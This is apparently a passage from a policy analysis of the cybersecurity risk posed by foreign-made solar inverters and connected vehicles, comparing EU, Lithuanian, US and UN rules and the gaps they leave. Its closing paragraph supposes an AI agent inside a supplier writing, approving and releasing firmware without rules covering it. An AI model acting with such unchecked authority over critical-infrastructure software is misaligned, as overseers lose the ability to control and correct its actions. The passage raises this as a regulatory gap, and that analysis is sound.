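A general shortage of inverters looks unlikely. Wood Mackenzie expects factories outside the high-risk group to be able to supply Europe with over 150 GW a year by the end of 2027, which it considers enough. But Chinese companies made over 80% of the inverters shipped to Europe in 2025, and buyers in eastern Europe told the consultancy that alternatives were hard to get locally. A Romanian developer would get little use from spare factory capacity in Germany or Spain without a local dealer, warranty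 service and an acceptable price.

Inverter supply could be tighter in the United States. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* forecasts that American factories will be able to make 40 GW of inverters a year by the end of 2026, less than the capacity officially forecast for new large solar plants alone. Existing models and conditionally approved ones should fill much of the gap at first.

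European inverter makers stand to gain from the funding rule. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told PV Tech that it could help to revitalise manufacturing in Europe. His organisation says that EU factories can already make over 100 GW of inverters a year and calls them highly cost-competitive, but Chinese companies would probably have a smaller share of the market if that description were accurate. The makers' interest is a good reason to ask what the rule achieves, though it doesn't make the security concern false.

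The rule achieves little in the short term. It affects about 21 GW of new solar inverters over four years, but about 200 GW of Europe's solar capacity already uses Chinese inverters. Europe would have to replace or isolate 194 GW of that capacity before the output of the rest, running at half power, fell below the 3 GW danger level. Davidson says the rule helps Europe's energy sovereignty but "does very little" for cybersecurity.

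Even a complete ban on new Chinese inverters would work slowly. If each inverter lasts 12 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of those in use today would still be running six years after the ban. A ban would therefore mainly keep dependence on them from growing, whereas limits on remote access could help within months.

The SunSpec Alliance, an industry body that writes communication standards for solar equipment, supports the American government's attention to cybersecurity but suggests that the government wrongly mixed security with trade policy. It would prefer that manufacturers from every country adopt signed firmware, encryption and proper access controls. The alliance certifies products against its own standards, so it would gain from that approach.

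In January 2026 China's foreign ministry called the proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act protectionist and said that Chinese companies had not endangered Europe's security. There is no public proof that a Chinese maker has disabled European inverters or buses on its government's orders. But a government does not need proof of a past attack to decide whom to trust with its grid, and China's own limits on remote access suggest that its officials would not accept a lack of past attacks as sufficient assurance at home.

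### What the rules leave out

| Rule | Who is affected | Effect on remote access | Machines already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU funding guidance, 2026 | Suppliers tied to four countries | No direct limit | Apparently not covered |
| Lithuanian law, 2024 | Makers from countries considered a threat | No remote control of plants above 100 kW | Covered |
| US inverter ban, 2026 | Makers that build abroad | Updates may continue until at least 2029 | Not covered |
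| US connected-vehicle rule, 2025 | Suppliers under Chinese or Russian control | Keeps their connectivity technology out of new cars | Not covered |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Every vehicle maker within scope | Maker must manage risks and updates | Monitoring continues after sale |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Nearly every maker of connected products | Sets security requirements | Mostly new products |

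Small rooftop systems are poorly covered, although the manufacturer usually has the most direct access to them. The EU's funding rule mostly affects demand from large plants, and Lithuania's law starts at 100 kilowatts. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, mainly applies to medium-sized and large companies. The American ban and the Cyber Resilience Act cover home inverters, but mainly new ones.

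The exclusion rules mostly do not apply to domestic makers. A Spanish inverter company must tell the FCC who can update its products to get approval. An American competitor that builds its inverters in the United States does not have to, even though a flaw in them would be just as useful to an intruder.

Farm machinery has even fewer rules. Of the two UN regulations, only the one on updates covers tractors. The American vehicle rule applies only to vehicles made mainly for public roads. The Cyber Resilience Act does appear to cover tractors, because its exemption for vehicles refers to EU rules for road vehicles. The Deere settlement is about repairs, not remote commands. Neither Europe nor the United States seems to have a rule limiting how many harvesters one company can lock at once.

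None of these rules specifically covers an AI system working inside an approved supplier. A supplier can meet every requirement on ownership and location and still let an AI write, approve and release its firmware. The American questionnaire includes a question about who is responsible for updates, but naming a company would probably be enough. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply or road traffic as high-risk, but a coding assistant in an inverter maker's software department would probably not count as a safety component. Regulation 155 comes closest, since it already requires carmakers to consider abuse of access by their staff. An approval authority could ask carmakers to consider the same risk from AI agents with staff accounts, though the regulation does not mention them.
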